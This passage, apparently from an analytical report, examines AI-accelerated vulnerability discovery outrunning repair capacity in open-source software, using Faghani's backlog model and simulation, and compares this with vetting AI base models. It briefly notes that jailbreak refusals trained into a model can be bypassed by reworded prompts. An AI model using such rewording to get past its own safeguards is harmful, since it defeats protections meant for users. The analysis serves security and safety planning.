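Repair has been much faster where the people who find flaws also own the code. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Business customers of another Anthropic tool patched more than 2,100 in three weeks. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to businesses repairing their own code, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers. Some of those volunteers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. The OpenJS Foundation, which supports many JavaScript projects, paused all its security operations from 17 September to 6 October 2026 to give people a rest (Gascón, 2026, *Newsletter #017*).

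Anthropic responded by offering more reports to projects that want them. Its OSS Scanner, launched in October, sends findings without human review to critical projects that sign up. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* describes the service as suitable for projects that can already keep up with reports of serious flaws. Even these projects need time to read the extra reports. VulnCheck counted 34 published reports to curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. Curl's maintainers had rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, accepted six as minor vulnerabilities and not yet assessed the other nine.

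### When discovery outpaces repair

Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, gives a mathematical account of this problem. It models a company's computer systems, not open-source projects, but its main condition applies to any team that has to repair what others find. Suppose a team learns of d flaws a month without AI, AI multiplies that number by k, and a share θ of the findings need a repair. If the team can repair μ flaws a month, the backlog stays under control only if

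θ × k × d < μ.

For example, suppose a team learns of four flaws a month, half of which need repair, and can repair five. The team can keep up if AI speeds up discovery by a factor of up to 2.5. If AI speeds it up fourfold, eight flaws that need repair arrive each month and the backlog grows by three. The growth may slow as the team runs out of old flaws to find, but new code keeps adding more. To keep the backlog from growing in the long run, the team has to repair flaws at least as fast as they enter the software and are found.

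The open-source part of Glasswing seems not to have met this condition. Between May and November, the number of reported flaws rose by about 650 a month and the number of patches by about 100. If more than about 15% of the reports needed a patch, the backlog was growing. The comparison is rough, because patches take time to write and Anthropic removed duplicates from the November count.

Cheap scanning of many projects therefore prevents little harm if nobody can repair the flaws it finds. Suppose 1,000 small projects can each repair two flaws a month. Scanning that raises the number found in each project from one to two a month doubles the number of repairs. Raising it from two to 20 adds no repairs, and attackers with similar tools may find the 18 unrepaired flaws. At that point, funding maintainers does more good than funding scanning.

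More findings could still help a team repair the worst flaws first, but someone has to sort them. Faghani assumes that teams get worse at sorting when reports arrive faster than they can assess them, so serious flaws wait behind trivial ones. Attackers may also be getting faster. If a repair takes 30 days and attackers need 20 to exploit the flaw, users are exposed for 10 days. If AI halves the attackers' time, the exposure doubles to 20 days.

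Faghani also simulated a network of 260 systems with a few hubs, in which AI found flaws eight times as fast as before. Doubling repair capacity left a risk score of 0.66, compared with 0.83 for weakening the links between systems by 60%. Doing both reduced it to 0.62. Faghani claims in the abstract that weakening links can do more than faster repair in networks with hubs, but in this simulation doubling repair capacity left a lower risk score. The simulation used invented data, so we can't tell from it how large either effect would be in a real company.

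### Where the comparison with AI models fails

The npm results probably overstate what a safety team could achieve by vetting base models. Packages that depend on a vetted package run the vetted code itself, and they get any repair to it when they accept an update. A repair to a base model doesn't reach existing fine-tunes unless their makers repeat the fine-tuning on the repaired model. Vetting 300 base models could therefore leave much more risk in their derivatives than vetting 300 packages leaves on npm, even if the derivatives depend on those models just as heavily.

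Adapters are more like software packages, because some still work after the original model changes. A patch for a whole model family could also help, but only if people apply it, and public code still refers to thousands of flagged models.

Many model flaws also have no complete fix. If a program writes too much data into a block of memory, a programmer can add a length check and test that the error no longer occurs. But after a team trains a model to refuse a jailbreak, a different wording may still work. In Faghani's model, a flaw is gone once the team repairs it. With AI models, some repaired flaws would come back, so a team would need more capacity than the condition suggests.

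People who misuse AI can switch models, but someone who wants to break into a particular bank has to find a weakness in the software that bank uses. Popularity is therefore a better guide to where protection is needed in software than it is for deliberate misuse of AI.

Hosted models are in some ways easier to protect than open-source packages. The provider controls the model and has paid staff, so it is more like Mozilla than a volunteer. If it has enough staff to fix flaws, finding more of them is likely to lead to repairs. A hobbyist who published a fine-tune two years ago may not read the report. Before paying to scan thousands of such models, a safety team should find out who would act on the results and set aside part of the budget to help them.
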